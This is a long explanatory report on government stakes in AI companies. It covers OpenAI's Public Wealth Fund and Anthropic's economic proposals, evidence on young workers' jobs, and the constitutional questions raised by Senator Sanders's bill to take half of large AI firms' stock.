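China also invests in AI companies in a more conventional way. In January 2025 state investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. Cities compete to attract AI companies, and in March 2025 state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put a total of 1.8 billion yuan into Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. Local governments usually want jobs, tax revenue and a local AI industry from these investments, as well as a financial return.

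### Four purposes

Governments own shares in AI companies to earn a financial return, to secure a national supply of AI, to control what a company does, or to provide income for citizens. A single investment can have several of these purposes, but a government must act differently as a shareholder to pursue each one.

| Investor | What it holds | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GIC and QIA | Minority stakes in Anthropic | Return |
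| MGX | Minority stakes in Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX | Return, along with a larger AI industry in Abu Dhabi |
| UK Sovereign AI Unit | Stakes in start-ups, and rights to invest later | National supply |
| Bpifrance | A minority stake in Mistral, and part of a data center venture | National supply |
| South Korea's growth fund | Loans and shares in strategic industries | National supply, with some return for savers |
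| China's special management shares | About 1 percent, with a board seat | Control |
| China's national and city AI funds | Minority stakes in developers | National supply and local growth |

A fund that wants a return should sell when someone offers more than its shares are worth. The British government may have to refuse such an offer if it wants to keep a company in the country, as it might have wished to do when Google bought DeepMind. Its minority stakes would rarely let it block a sale, though a 2021 law lets ministers stop takeovers that threaten national security. Seeking a return also conflicts with a country's interest in buying cheap AI services, because a fund that depends on developers' profits gains when prices are high.

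None of these holdings pays a dividend to every citizen. MGX's $20 billion gain on Anthropic equals about $20,000 for each of the UAE's roughly 1 million citizens, but part of it may belong to outside investors, and the rest goes to a company that Abu Dhabi's rulers control. Citizens may benefit later through public spending. The link between investment returns and public spending is clearer in Singapore, where the government can use up to half of the expected long-term return on its reserves, including those GIC manages, in its yearly budget. Norway's oil fund also supports the budget, and its global portfolio includes shares in Alphabet and Meta.

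### Countries without a frontier developer

Norway, Qatar and Singapore show that a country with savings can share in the developers' profits without having a developer of its own. Since Anthropic's IPO, any government has been able to buy the company's shares on the stock exchange. The United States generally does not tax foreign investors' profits from selling American shares, so they can keep most of what they make.

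That is little help to a poor country. The countries that can most easily afford shares in AI companies are those that need the income least. A government that has to borrow at 10 percent to buy shares loses money if they return less than 10 percent a year, and a crash would leave it with the debt.

The main American plans for public ownership would pay only people in the United States. The fund Altman proposed in 2021 was for adult citizens, and OpenAI's more recent Public Wealth Fund would also be limited to US citizens. If a developer donated new shares to an American fund, foreign governments that already own shares would bear part of the cost. For example, if Anthropic gave a fund 5 percent of the company in new shares, every existing stake would lose 5 percent of its value. MGX would lose at least $1 billion on a stake worth $20 billion or more.

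Including the rest of the world would make the payments much smaller. Five percent of Anthropic was worth about $79 billion in early December 2026, by the lower of the two published valuations. Divided equally, that is around $230 for each US resident but less than $10 for each person in the world. The sum would have to be many times larger to matter to most people, though $10 is worth far more to someone in extreme poverty than to the average American. The Windfall Clause allows for spending abroad, but only if companies sign it and then earn enormous profits.

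Countries without a developer can also benefit by using AI, especially the models that Chinese companies let anyone download. Cheap AI could raise incomes even where nobody owns shares in a developer. It would do less for workers who provide services to richer countries, such as call-center work and routine programming, if customers there switched to software.

A government could tax what AI developers sell to its residents instead of owning shares in them. Several countries already tax the local revenue of large technology companies and could extend these taxes to AI services. The United States regards these taxes as discrimination against American companies and has threatened tariffs in response. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

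## The companies' own plans, October 2025 to June 2026

Between October 2025 and June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published plans for an economy in which AI does much of the work people are now paid for. The plans range from power lines to a national investment fund. Taxpayers and other employers would provide most of the money.

### The Public Wealth Fund as OpenAI wrote it

OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* on 6 April 2026. The 13-page paper sets out 20 ideas, which the company called "intentionally early and exploratory". OpenAI argued that markets usually spread prosperity well enough on their own, but that superintelligence would change work too much for existing institutions to cope. It admitted that the gains might go mainly to a few firms, including OpenAI.

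OpenAI's proposal for a Public Wealth Fund is one paragraph long, and Gardels quotes it at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. It would buy a diversified mix of long-term assets in AI companies and other businesses that use AI. OpenAI suggested, but did not promise, that the returns "could be distributed directly to citizens". It did not specify who would pay into the fund, writing only that policymakers and AI companies should decide together how to "best seed the Fund".

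OpenAI did not specify the fund's size, the contribution rate or how to set the yearly payout. It also did not say who would choose the investments or vote the shares. As written, the plan leaves out permanent residents who are not citizens, although Alaska's dividend includes them.

The missing contribution matters mainly because the sums are so large. Paying $1,000 a year to roughly 320 million citizens would cost $320 billion. If the fund could withdraw 5 percent of its value each year, as Alaska's can, it would need $6.4 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined valuation of about $1.2 trillion when the proposal appeared. Had the fund owned both companies outright, a 5 percent withdrawal would have paid each citizen about $190 a year.

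Sam Altman had been more specific in 2021, when he proposed financing an American Equity Fund with a yearly tax that large companies would pay in stock. Gardels, the editor of Noema Magazine, suggested that the new fund could use the same tax. OpenAI did not include the tax in its paper.

The fund would also have had trouble buying the shares it was meant to hold, because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange in April 2026. An ordinary index fund would have held them only indirectly, through investors such as Microsoft and Alphabet. To own shares directly, the fund would have had to negotiate with the companies or wait for their IPOs.

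### Electricity and access to AI

OpenAI wanted governments and private investors to share the cost of high-voltage power lines, on terms that protect taxpayers from commercial losses. Its paper also said data centers should pay the full cost of their energy instead of passing part of it on to households, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. OpenAI had already promised this in March, when it signed the White House pledge on new power.

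The plan would still use public money. *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (Salvaggio, 2026) points to the plan's investment credits and subsidies for energy. OpenAI would benefit from a larger grid even if it paid the full price for its electricity, because a shortage of power limits how much computing it can sell.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check whether data centers cover their costs. In *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, the law professor and former European Commission official Paul Nemitz (2026) noted that OpenAI proposed no duty to disclose how much energy and water the centers use. He reported that Microsoft and Google had returned blank forms or no data when Dutch authorities asked about energy.

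Another proposal, the "Right to AI", would treat access to AI as essential infrastructure and provide free or cheap service to people who could not otherwise afford it. If the government paid for that access, some of the money would go to OpenAI. A public wealth fund would return part of any extra profit to citizens, but OpenAI did not make either proposal depend on the other.

### Working time, benefits and a say at work

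OpenAI's best-known suggestion for workers was a 32-hour week at full pay. Governments would encourage employers and unions to run temporary trials that kept output and service constant, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*. If a trial succeeded, workers would keep the hours saved as a shorter week, as paid leave they could save up, or as both.

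To produce as much in 32 hours as in 40, a worker has to produce 25 percent more per hour. The largest British trial of a shorter week, in 2022, tested a smaller cut, with average hours falling from about 38 to 34. Of its 61 companies, 56 continued with the shorter week when the trial ended, but the companies had volunteered and there was no comparison group. The trial shows that some employers can shorten the week without harm, but it provides little evidence about employers who would rather use AI to cut staff.

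Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a compulsory version in 2024. His bill would have lowered the overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over four years and barred employers from cutting pay to compensate. OpenAI's trials would leave the decision to employers.

The paper contains other ideas for spreading the gains. Companies that save money through AI could put more into their employees' pensions, health care and childcare, which OpenAI called an "efficiency dividend". People they had laid off would get nothing from it. Portable benefits would stay with a worker who changed jobs. People who lost work to AI could train for jobs in care and education, and a "family benefit" would pay for some care at home. Governments already fund much of the work in care and education, so creating many more of these jobs would require tax revenue as well as training.

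OpenAI also wanted unemployment benefits, cash help and training vouchers to expand automatically when labor-market indicators crossed a threshold, then shrink again as conditions improved. The United States already has a similar program, which gives unemployed people in a state extra weeks of benefits when the share of insured workers claiming unemployment benefits reaches 5 percent and is at least 120 percent of its level in the two previous years. Automatic increases take effect faster than ones Congress has to pass, but they depend on choosing the right indicator. A statewide unemployment rate, for example, could miss a collapse in one occupation.

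OpenAI proposed giving workers a formal say, but not a veto, in how their employers use AI. It suggested starting with dangerous and repetitive tasks, and avoiding uses that add to workloads or reduce pay. A 1935 US law prohibits employers from dominating or supporting labor organizations, so a company that set up its own employee committee to discuss pay and workloads could break the law, even if the committee were only consultative. A union could legally negotiate over the same subjects, but only about 6 percent of private-sector workers belong to one.

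### Who would pay the taxes

OpenAI expected AI to move income from wages to profits and capital gains, which would weaken the payroll taxes that finance Social Security. *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* therefore lists higher capital gains taxes for the rich, taxes on corporate income or on "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly "taxes related to automated labor", but gives no rates. It also lists tax incentives for employers that keep and retrain staff.

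Suppose a company replaces a single worker earning $100,000 with software that costs nothing. The government loses about $15,300 in payroll tax, which is dedicated to Social Security and Medicare, and about $13,000 in income tax. The company saves the salary and its half of the payroll tax, so it owes up to $22,600 more in corporate tax. Total revenue falls by nearly $6,000.

If the software instead costs as much as the worker did, the company's profit does not change and the money goes to the AI developer. A developer that spends more than it earns, as OpenAI does, may owe no corporate tax on that money. Higher capital gains taxes might not help for years either, because shareholders owe them only when they sell. A tax on AI use would raise money immediately, but would also discourage uses that benefit everyone.

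Anthropic's Dario Amodei had suggested such a tax in an interview with Axios in May 2025. The government would take about 3 percent of what a developer earned each time someone used a model. If developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, the tax would raise $3 billion, or about $9 for each US resident. A 3 percent tax could pay for a useful retraining program but not for a basic income.

### Anthropic's list of October 2025

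Anthropic published its own ideas six months before OpenAI did. *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes them as proposals that "merit further study". Many came from outside economists, and the company did not commit to any.

*Preparing for AI's economic impact* matches policies to different amounts of disruption. It recommends training and tax reform if AI changes work only modestly. If AI displaces a moderate number of workers, governments could add special assistance for them and tax computing power. The paper lists sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI under the most disruptive scenario. Anthropic therefore treated public ownership as something governments might need later, while OpenAI proposed its fund without specifying any condition.

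The scenarios do not show what a government could lose by waiting to buy a stake. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold in the 13 months between the list and the IPO, and a government that waited for proof of disruption would have missed that growth. A government that taxed AI profits instead could start after the disruption and miss less.

The special assistance would resemble Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program that offered training and longer unemployment benefits to workers who lost their jobs to imports. Its authorization lapsed in 2022. Applicants had to show that trade had contributed to their layoff. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be harder, since an employer may adopt AI, lose customers and reorganize in the same year.

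### Amodei's essay and the $200 million

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic released proposals on safety and jobs, along with an essay by Amodei. Brookings called Anthropic the first leading developer to publish an economic policy framework, though OpenAI had covered most of the same subjects in April.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei suspected that powerful AI would make growth fast and hard to stop, while replacing human thinking more broadly than earlier technologies did. The difficulty would then be sharing the gains, whereas governments normally worry that redistribution will slow growth. He considered lasting job loss undesirable but saw a "decent possibility" that it would happen whatever companies and governments did to prevent it.

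He first proposed better official statistics, because governments have data on employment that AI companies lack. He then proposed slowing job losses through training grants, tax incentives for employers that avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If demand for labor fell permanently, he expected governments to need something like a universal basic income, paid for by taxes on "relevant companies" or higher capital gains taxes. Another option was a capital account for every citizen.

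Good evidence supports wage insurance. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to older workers earning less than $50,000, paying half the gap between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $4,000 a year. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more over the next few years, and that the program probably paid for itself. It worked partly because lower-paid jobs were available, and if AI removed those too, workers would have no new wage to top up.

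The evidence for paying employers to keep staff is weaker. During the pandemic, the Paycheck Protection Program lent small businesses about $800 billion, which they did not have to repay if they kept up their payrolls. David Autor and colleagues estimated that only 23 to 34 percent of the money went to workers who would otherwise have lost their jobs. Amodei was prepared to accept some waste to gain time, and a permanent tax credit could have stricter conditions, but it would still have to identify which jobs were at risk.

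Anthropic also committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy (Fortune, 2026). This greatly expanded its Economic Futures Program, which began in 2025. Anthropic described the program as a combination of research grants, policy forums and data on how people use Claude, its AI model. The commitment equals about 0.3 percent of the $65 billion the company had raised the month before.

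The money will mostly pay for research on job losses rather than compensation for displaced workers. Divided among 1 million of them, it would come to $200 each. It is a large sum for research, and good measurement could improve much bigger public programs, but the researchers would depend on a company with a strong interest in their findings.

### Two approaches to safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted independent checks on the most capable models, but Anthropic asked for more government power. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposed developing standards and a network of auditors, then preparing for a time when a few models would need audits before and after release. OpenAI also proposed plans for containing dangerous models that had already spread, and a system for reporting accidents and near misses.

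Amodei wanted compulsory testing immediately, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft. Independent experts would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research, which makes the other three worse. The government could block a model only if the tests showed unacceptable risks in at least one of these areas, with safeguards against political favoritism.

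These safeguards would be especially important if the government also owned shares in the developers, because it would have a financial interest in its own decisions. Neither company proposed keeping the regulator separate from the shareholder.

On governance, OpenAI recommended that developers become public benefit corporations committed to sharing AI's benefits and to substantial charitable giving. OpenAI was already a public benefit corporation, so the recommendation would have required more of some competitors than of OpenAI. It also made a more demanding suggestion, that developers check models for hidden loyalties to a person or faction.

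| Area | OpenAI's proposals | What OpenAI pays | Anthropic's and Amodei's proposals | What Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Public-private financing for the grid; data centers cover their own energy costs | New power for its data centers, under the March 2026 White House pledge | AI companies absorb increases in electricity prices | Rate increases, under its own pledge |
| Safety | Audits for a few of the most capable models; incident reports; containment plans | No amount stated | Compulsory outside testing; government power to block a release | "Substantial financial backing" for its June proposals, with no separate amount for safety |
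| Workers | Trials of a 32-hour week; automatic and portable benefits; a say in how employers use AI | A share of $1 million in grants and up to $1 million in computing credits | Better data; wage insurance; training; incentives to avoid layoffs; income support if needed | An initial $200 million, mainly for research |
| Ownership | A Public Wealth Fund for every citizen | Nothing in the April paper | Capital accounts for all; sovereign wealth funds if disruption is severe | Nothing by June 2026; a share fund followed in October |

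### What has happened to young workers' jobs

Amodei warned in the same May 2025 interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. Nothing on that scale had happened by late 2026. The clearest sign of trouble was among people starting their careers, and economists disagreed about how much of that trouble AI had caused.

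The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The title of their paper begins "No Widespread Displacement". An August 2025 version, based on records from the large payroll company ADP, put the gap at 13 percent. It compared workers within the same firms, so that a bad year for a whole company would not look like an effect of AI. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not declined similarly.

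The 19 percent figure is a difference between groups, so it does not mean that AI destroyed 19 percent of young people's jobs. Some people who would once have become programmers may have found other work. The exposure measure also estimates which tasks AI can do and does not record how each employer used it.

The Banque de France (2026) found in *Generative AI* that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total employment. This is consistent with employers leaving vacancies unfilled instead of dismissing staff. The fall in permanent hiring could also mean that young people were getting temporary contracts.

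Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Hiring of young Canadians also fell in occupations with little exposure to AI, which suggests a weak economy or some other general cause.

The timing makes it hard to separate these explanations. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom. Software jobs are highly exposed to AI and unusually sensitive to borrowing costs. The within-firm comparison addresses part of this problem, but it can't rule out that a company cut its junior programmers for financial reasons and kept its salespeople. The American result therefore seems to be good evidence of a gap for young workers, but weaker evidence that AI accounts for all of it.

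If employers respond to AI mainly by not hiring, much of what the companies proposed would not help the people affected. Wage insurance requires a previous wage, unemployment benefits normally require a work history, and incentives to avoid layoffs protect people who already have jobs. A graduate who never gets a first job would benefit more from training grants, subsidies for hiring beginners, or a payment to every citizen.

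### Unions, bills and laws

American unions have mostly sought protections they can enforce. In October 2025 the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US unions, started a campaign for stronger bargaining rights over AI, limits on harmful uses at work and a role for workers in developing the technology. OpenAI's paper makes some similar proposals, but the formal say it would give workers would not necessarily involve a union or a contract.

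Union contracts already contain some of the strongest protections for workers. In 2023 the Las Vegas casino workers' union won severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for workers whose jobs are eliminated by technology. The same year, Hollywood writers won a rule that studios cannot require them to use AI. These agreements protect workers with enough bargaining power to get them, but do little for those outside the union.

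Some unions also work with the developers. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers announced a $23 million training academy for teachers, funded by Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI contributed $10 million, part of it in technical help. That was several times what it later offered for research on its policy ideas.

The most direct response in Congress to AI layoffs was a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off because of AI, how many positions they had left unfilled and how many workers they had retrained. Counting unfilled positions is valuable because layoff figures miss them. But the reports would depend on employers' own explanations, and a company might blame AI for cuts that had other causes, or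 avoid mentioning AI to escape criticism.

New York has tried a simpler version. Since March 2025, its form for announcing mass layoffs has included a box for employers to tick if automation was a reason. In almost a year, reportedly no company ticked it. This could mean either that AI had caused few large layoffs in the state or that employers did not want to admit it.

In September 2025, Senator Mark Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into an "AI Horizon Fund" for retraining and infrastructure. The proposal would turn the companies' general support for workers into an obligation, but it was part of a plan, not finished tax legislation.

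Congress does not seem to have passed any of these measures by December 2026. It did pass one relevant law, the tax and spending act of July 2025, for other reasons. From July 2026, the act extended Pell Grants, the main federal scholarships for students from poorer families, to job training courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks. Someone who loses a job to AI may qualify, but the law does not pay their living costs or require anything of AI companies. California's legislature passed a bill in 2025 to stop employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire people, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

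### Critics and the companies' replies

Several critics read OpenAI's paper as an attempt to avoid regulation. Fortune (2026) reported the accusation that it was a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Salvaggio called it a "policymercial", meaning marketing in the form of a policy paper. One of his examples was the section on helping workers start businesses with AI, which gives the government no clear role.

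The critics' best evidence is OpenAI's response when legislators proposed similar rules. California's SB 1047, in 2024, would have required developers of the most advanced models to produce safety plans, undergo outside audits and report incidents. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it. OpenAI's paper also recommends audits and incident reports. Salvaggio allowed that the company might have objected to the details, or to a state making the rules. OpenAI had argued at the time that the federal government should regulate frontier AI. That position is coherent, but Congress had passed no such law, so developers were left with few binding rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order aimed at reducing state regulation (Fortune, 2026).

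Salvaggio also doubted that OpenAI would keep voluntary promises. He wrote that the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling superintelligence, but delivered 1 to 2 percent before disbanding the team.

His criticism of the Public Wealth Fund is less convincing. He thought the fund would in effect put every citizen into an AI mutual fund and make social programs depend on the industry's success. OpenAI proposed that the fund hold diversified assets, including ordinary businesses, so that dependence would be a serious danger mainly if the fund received only AI shares.

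Nemitz objected that contributions to the fund would be voluntary. OpenAI's wording leaves this open, since policymakers and companies working together could still agree on a tax, but it gives the companies a part in deciding what they owe. Nemitz also rejected the comparison with the New Deal, which OpenAI had used as a model. He argued that workers won the reforms of the 1930s through political struggle against employers, and that the results were legal obligations.

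OpenAI responded to such criticism mainly by paying for outside research. It received more than 400 responses to the paper and in August 2026 chose 14 projects to share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in computing credits. The cash is about 0.0008 percent of the $122 billion OpenAI had raised in March. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) accepts that technology companies should not make these choices alone and invites the researchers to challenge its assumptions.

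Some of the projects address gaps in the April paper. The Tax Foundation will compare ways to tax an economy with more AI and less labor income. The Progressive Policy Institute will design "livelihood insurance" that pays out when a whole occupation declines, so workers would not have to prove AI took their job. A European think tank will compare social wealth funds with employee ownership and other models. No union is among the recipients. The results are due in 2027.

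In October 2025 David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulations that would hurt smaller competitors. Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported a California transparency law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. In his June essay he added that he warned about job losses so that governments could prepare, not to be a "prophet of doom".

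Anthropic's support for that law, and for similar ones in New York and Illinois, makes its safety proposals more credible than a paper alone would. Neither company has a comparable record on jobs. Both named taxes they might have to pay themselves, but neither had backed a particular tax bill by June 2026.

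## The Sanders bill to take half the stock, June 2026

On 18 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which would make large AI companies give half their stock to the federal government in a single payment, including the voting rights. Like the plan Altman published in 2021, it is a tax paid in stock, but Altman's yearly tax would have taken decades to transfer half of a company.

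The idea came from two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, who had proposed in *Sharing the Algorithm* a one-time tax that AI companies would pay in shares. Polcz also helped draft the bill, according to UC Davis School of Law's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill Based on Professor Polcz's Research*. The professors' proposal was more cautious than the bill because they did not want the government to receive a controlling interest.

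### Which companies would pay

The bill covers any corporation or partnership that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. It counts revenue from AI data centers, the chips and other equipment inside them, advanced robotics, and AI models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. The tax would therefore apply to chipmakers such as Nvidia and Intel, cloud companies, and makers of industrial robots, as well as frontier developers.

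Companies under common control would have to add their revenue together, so an owner could not avoid the threshold by splitting up a business. But the threshold would be harsh on growing companies. A start-up worth $4 billion would owe nothing with revenue of $199 million, but would owe $2 billion in stock once its revenue reached $201 million. Some founders would probably hold down sales to stay below the threshold or sell the company before reaching it.

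A company with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from its AI business. Afterwards, the AI company could not own or lend to a non-AI business, share directors with one or join one in a joint venture. A company with other lines of business also could not hold the AI company. Read literally, this rule would force Microsoft to give up its stake in OpenAI, and Google and Amazon to give up theirs in Anthropic. The deadline looks unrealistic, since AT&T needed almost two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

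### New shares for the fund

A company would pay by issuing new shares until the government held half its stock. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, which would halve the value of the existing owners' holdings.

The fund's half would not shrink afterwards. Each time the company issued more shares, it would have to give the fund an equal number, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) explains. This would apply even to shares issued to employees under awards that predated the law.

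The rule would make it expensive to raise money. Suppose a company already subject to the tax is worth $90 billion and sells new shares for $10 billion. It is then worth $100 billion, and the fund's half rises from $45 billion to $50 billion although the fund has paid nothing. The new investors hold $10 billion, which leaves the earlier private owners with $40 billion, down from $45 billion. They lose 50 cents for every dollar the company raises. Anthropic's IPO raised $91.6 billion for the company, so its earlier private owners would have lost about $46 billion.

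### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the speaker of the House. One member would represent labor, and another would represent public safety or national security. Three would need experience in investment, AI or privacy. No more than four could belong to the same party, and none could own shares in the companies.

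The president could dismiss commission members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. Bearer-Friend and Polcz's *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left* compares the commission to the Federal Reserve. The limit on dismissal may be weaker than it looks, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has struck down similar limits for the heads of other agencies.

The fund would receive half of every class of stock, so founders could not protect themselves with special voting shares. Anthropic, for example, would apparently have to issue the fund a second copy of its founders' Class F share and of its trust's Class T share. The bill has no rule for resolving disagreements between the two holders of a class.

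With half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needs a majority. At a company with many small shareholders, some of whom never vote, it could usually pass such decisions too. The commission would also choose as many directors as its shares allowed.

Those directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even at the expense of profits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders proposes AI tax to give everyone $1,000 a month* (2026) objects that this contradicts the bill's purpose, because a company that acts against its financial interests will have less to share. Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge the conflict but argue that a lower return is tolerable because revenue is only one of the aims.

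Another restriction could frustrate Sanders's aim of letting the public slow AI down. The bill bars the commission from voting its shares in any way that coordinates the conduct of competitors. Voting to delay new models at both OpenAI and Anthropic might break that rule, and delaying them at only one company would help the other.

### What $7 trillion would pay

The official summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, or about $20,500 for each of roughly 342 million US residents. A 5 percent yearly payout would come to $350 billion, or about $1,020 per resident, though the payment depends heavily on the assumptions.

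| Assumption | Value of the fund | Value per person | Yearly payment at 5% | Yearly payment at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $1,020 | $610 |
| Valuations fall by half | $3.5 trillion | $10,200 | $510 | $310 |
| Half of the top seven AI companies, by a critic's estimate | $2.5 trillion | $7,300 | $370 | $220 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic alone, early December 2026 | $1.4 trillion | $4,100 | $210 | $120 |

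The 3 percent column uses the rate Norway expects its oil fund to sustain. The $2.5 trillion estimate comes from a Washington Examiner opinion article, *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab*, which noted that the total could rise once OpenAI and Anthropic went public.

Sanders's summary does not break down the $7 trillion, but most of it must come from companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Those two had a combined valuation of about $1.8 trillion in June 2026, so half of both was worth $0.9 trillion, or 13 percent of the total. The other $6.1 trillion would require half of AI businesses worth another $12.2 trillion. Nvidia, Alphabet and Microsoft were together worth about $12 trillion at the end of 2025, but that includes their businesses outside AI, which the bill would not take.

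That distinction matters far more for Alphabet, Google's parent, than for Nvidia, which gets most of its revenue from AI data centers. If Alphabet is worth $4 trillion and a quarter of that counts as AI, the fund receives $500 billion. If web search also counts, because it now relies on Google's AI models, the fund could receive up to $2 trillion. At a 5 percent payout, the difference is worth about $220 a year to each resident. The bill's definition includes any business with "activities related to" AI services, which could support either reading.

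Nobody would have a legal right to a payment. Congress would have to approve the money each year and could spend it on health care, education, housing or the environment instead. Alaska's legislature has used the same freedom to cut its dividend.

The fund would also need cash for its payouts. The bill bars any payout that would require selling shares, and the developers pay no dividends. For the fund to receive $350 billion a year, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion, because their other shareholders would receive as much as the fund. A loss-making developer such as OpenAI could not contribute.

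Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggest that the fund could regularly sell some shares, or borrow against them, and still have plenty of influence. That is true for a few years, but selling 5 percent of its holding every year would reduce the fund's stake from 50 percent to about 30 percent after ten years. The first year's sales would also be nearly four times the size of Anthropic's record IPO.

Sen. Bernie Sanders promised in his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the government would not. Taxpayers would have put in no money, but the fund would own half of each company, so it would take half of any loss. That would hurt households that had come to rely on the payment. The bill bars the fund from rescuing a failing AI company, though Congress could still do so with other money.

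### A tax or a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, but not when it collects a tax. If courts treated the Sanders levy as a taking, the government would have to pay the owners full price for their shares.

Before the bill's text appeared, Ilya Somin, a law professor who is also affiliated with the Cato Institute, argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that the plan would be a taking. He argued that seizing half a business is a seizure whatever Congress calls it, since otherwise the government could take over a house by calling the right to use it a tax payment. The Supreme Court has found a taking in a much smaller intrusion, when New York made a building's owner accept a cable box on the roof. Somin also pointed out that Sanders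 openly wants control of the companies, whereas an ordinary tax leaves the owner in charge.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz answer that issuing new shares dilutes the old ones without confiscating any of them. They also cite a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore its oyster beds. The Court regarded the shells as ordinary articles of commerce, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the same reasoning could apply to stock.

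They concede that the hardest point is whether stock is fungible, meaning any unit can replace any other, as with cash. Courts are more likely to find a taking when the government demands a specific asset, and no court has decided whether publicly traded shares are fungible. The argument that they are is stronger for Anthropic's listed shares, which have a market price every day, than for OpenAI's. Both companies' shares differ from oyster shells, however, because shares carry votes.

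According to Glogower (2024), a study of the constitutional limits on taxation, a payment looks more like a taking if it falls on one owner, targets a particular property, or serves a particular purpose. The Sanders levy would fall on a whole industry, which favors calling it a tax. But it would demand a particular property, and the money would go into a dedicated fund. Congress could improve the levy's chances of being upheld by setting the tax in dollars and letting companies pay in either cash or stock. Companies with enough cash would then keep their votes, and the government would not get the control Sanders wants.

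### The rule for direct taxes

Even if courts rejected the taking argument, they could still strike down the levy under another part of the Constitution, which requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. No stock tax on AI companies could meet that requirement. West Virginia, for example, has no frontier developer, but it has about 0.5 percent of the population and would have to supply about $35 billion of a $7 trillion tax. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from the requirement, which has also never applied to excises, or taxes on activities such as selling gasoline.

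Sanders's bill describes its tax as an excise on "systemically important AI activity", but the amount does not depend on how much of that activity a company does. A company with AI revenue of $201 million and one with $20 billion would both give up half their stock. Bearer-Friend and Polcz acknowledge that the tax will probably have the economic effect of a property tax.

The Supreme Court considered a related question in *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore owned part of an Indian toolmaker that had never paid them a dividend, as Washington Examiner's *Where's the line* (2026) recounts, and a 2017 law taxed them on their share of its past profits. The Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two because the company had received the income and Congress could attribute it to the owners. It did not decide whether Congress may tax wealth, or gains that nobody has yet received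 as income, though four justices indicated that taxing such gains would require apportionment.

The Court also offered a rough definition, quoted in the Independence Institute's *Clearing Up the Confusion About the Constitution's Term "Direct Taxes"* (2025). Direct taxes generally fall on "persons or property", and indirect ones on "activities and transactions". Under that definition, Sanders's tax has features of both a direct tax on owning an AI company and an indirect tax on doing AI business.

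Opponents could cite a 2012 ruling, quoted in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *More on Moore*, in which the Court said it had continued to treat taxes on personal property as direct. Shares are personal property. Supporters could cite *Taxation and the Constitution, Reconsidered*, a study of the Court's past cases. It argues that when a tax could be either an excise or a direct tax, judges should read "excise" broadly and "direct tax" narrowly. Glogower also wants the Court to read "direct tax" narrowly again.

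The scholars therefore disagree about both what the law is and what it should be. A cash tax on AI revenue would be much easier to defend than this bill, which uses an untested form of payment, sets an extremely high rate and openly aims for control.

### How companies might avoid it

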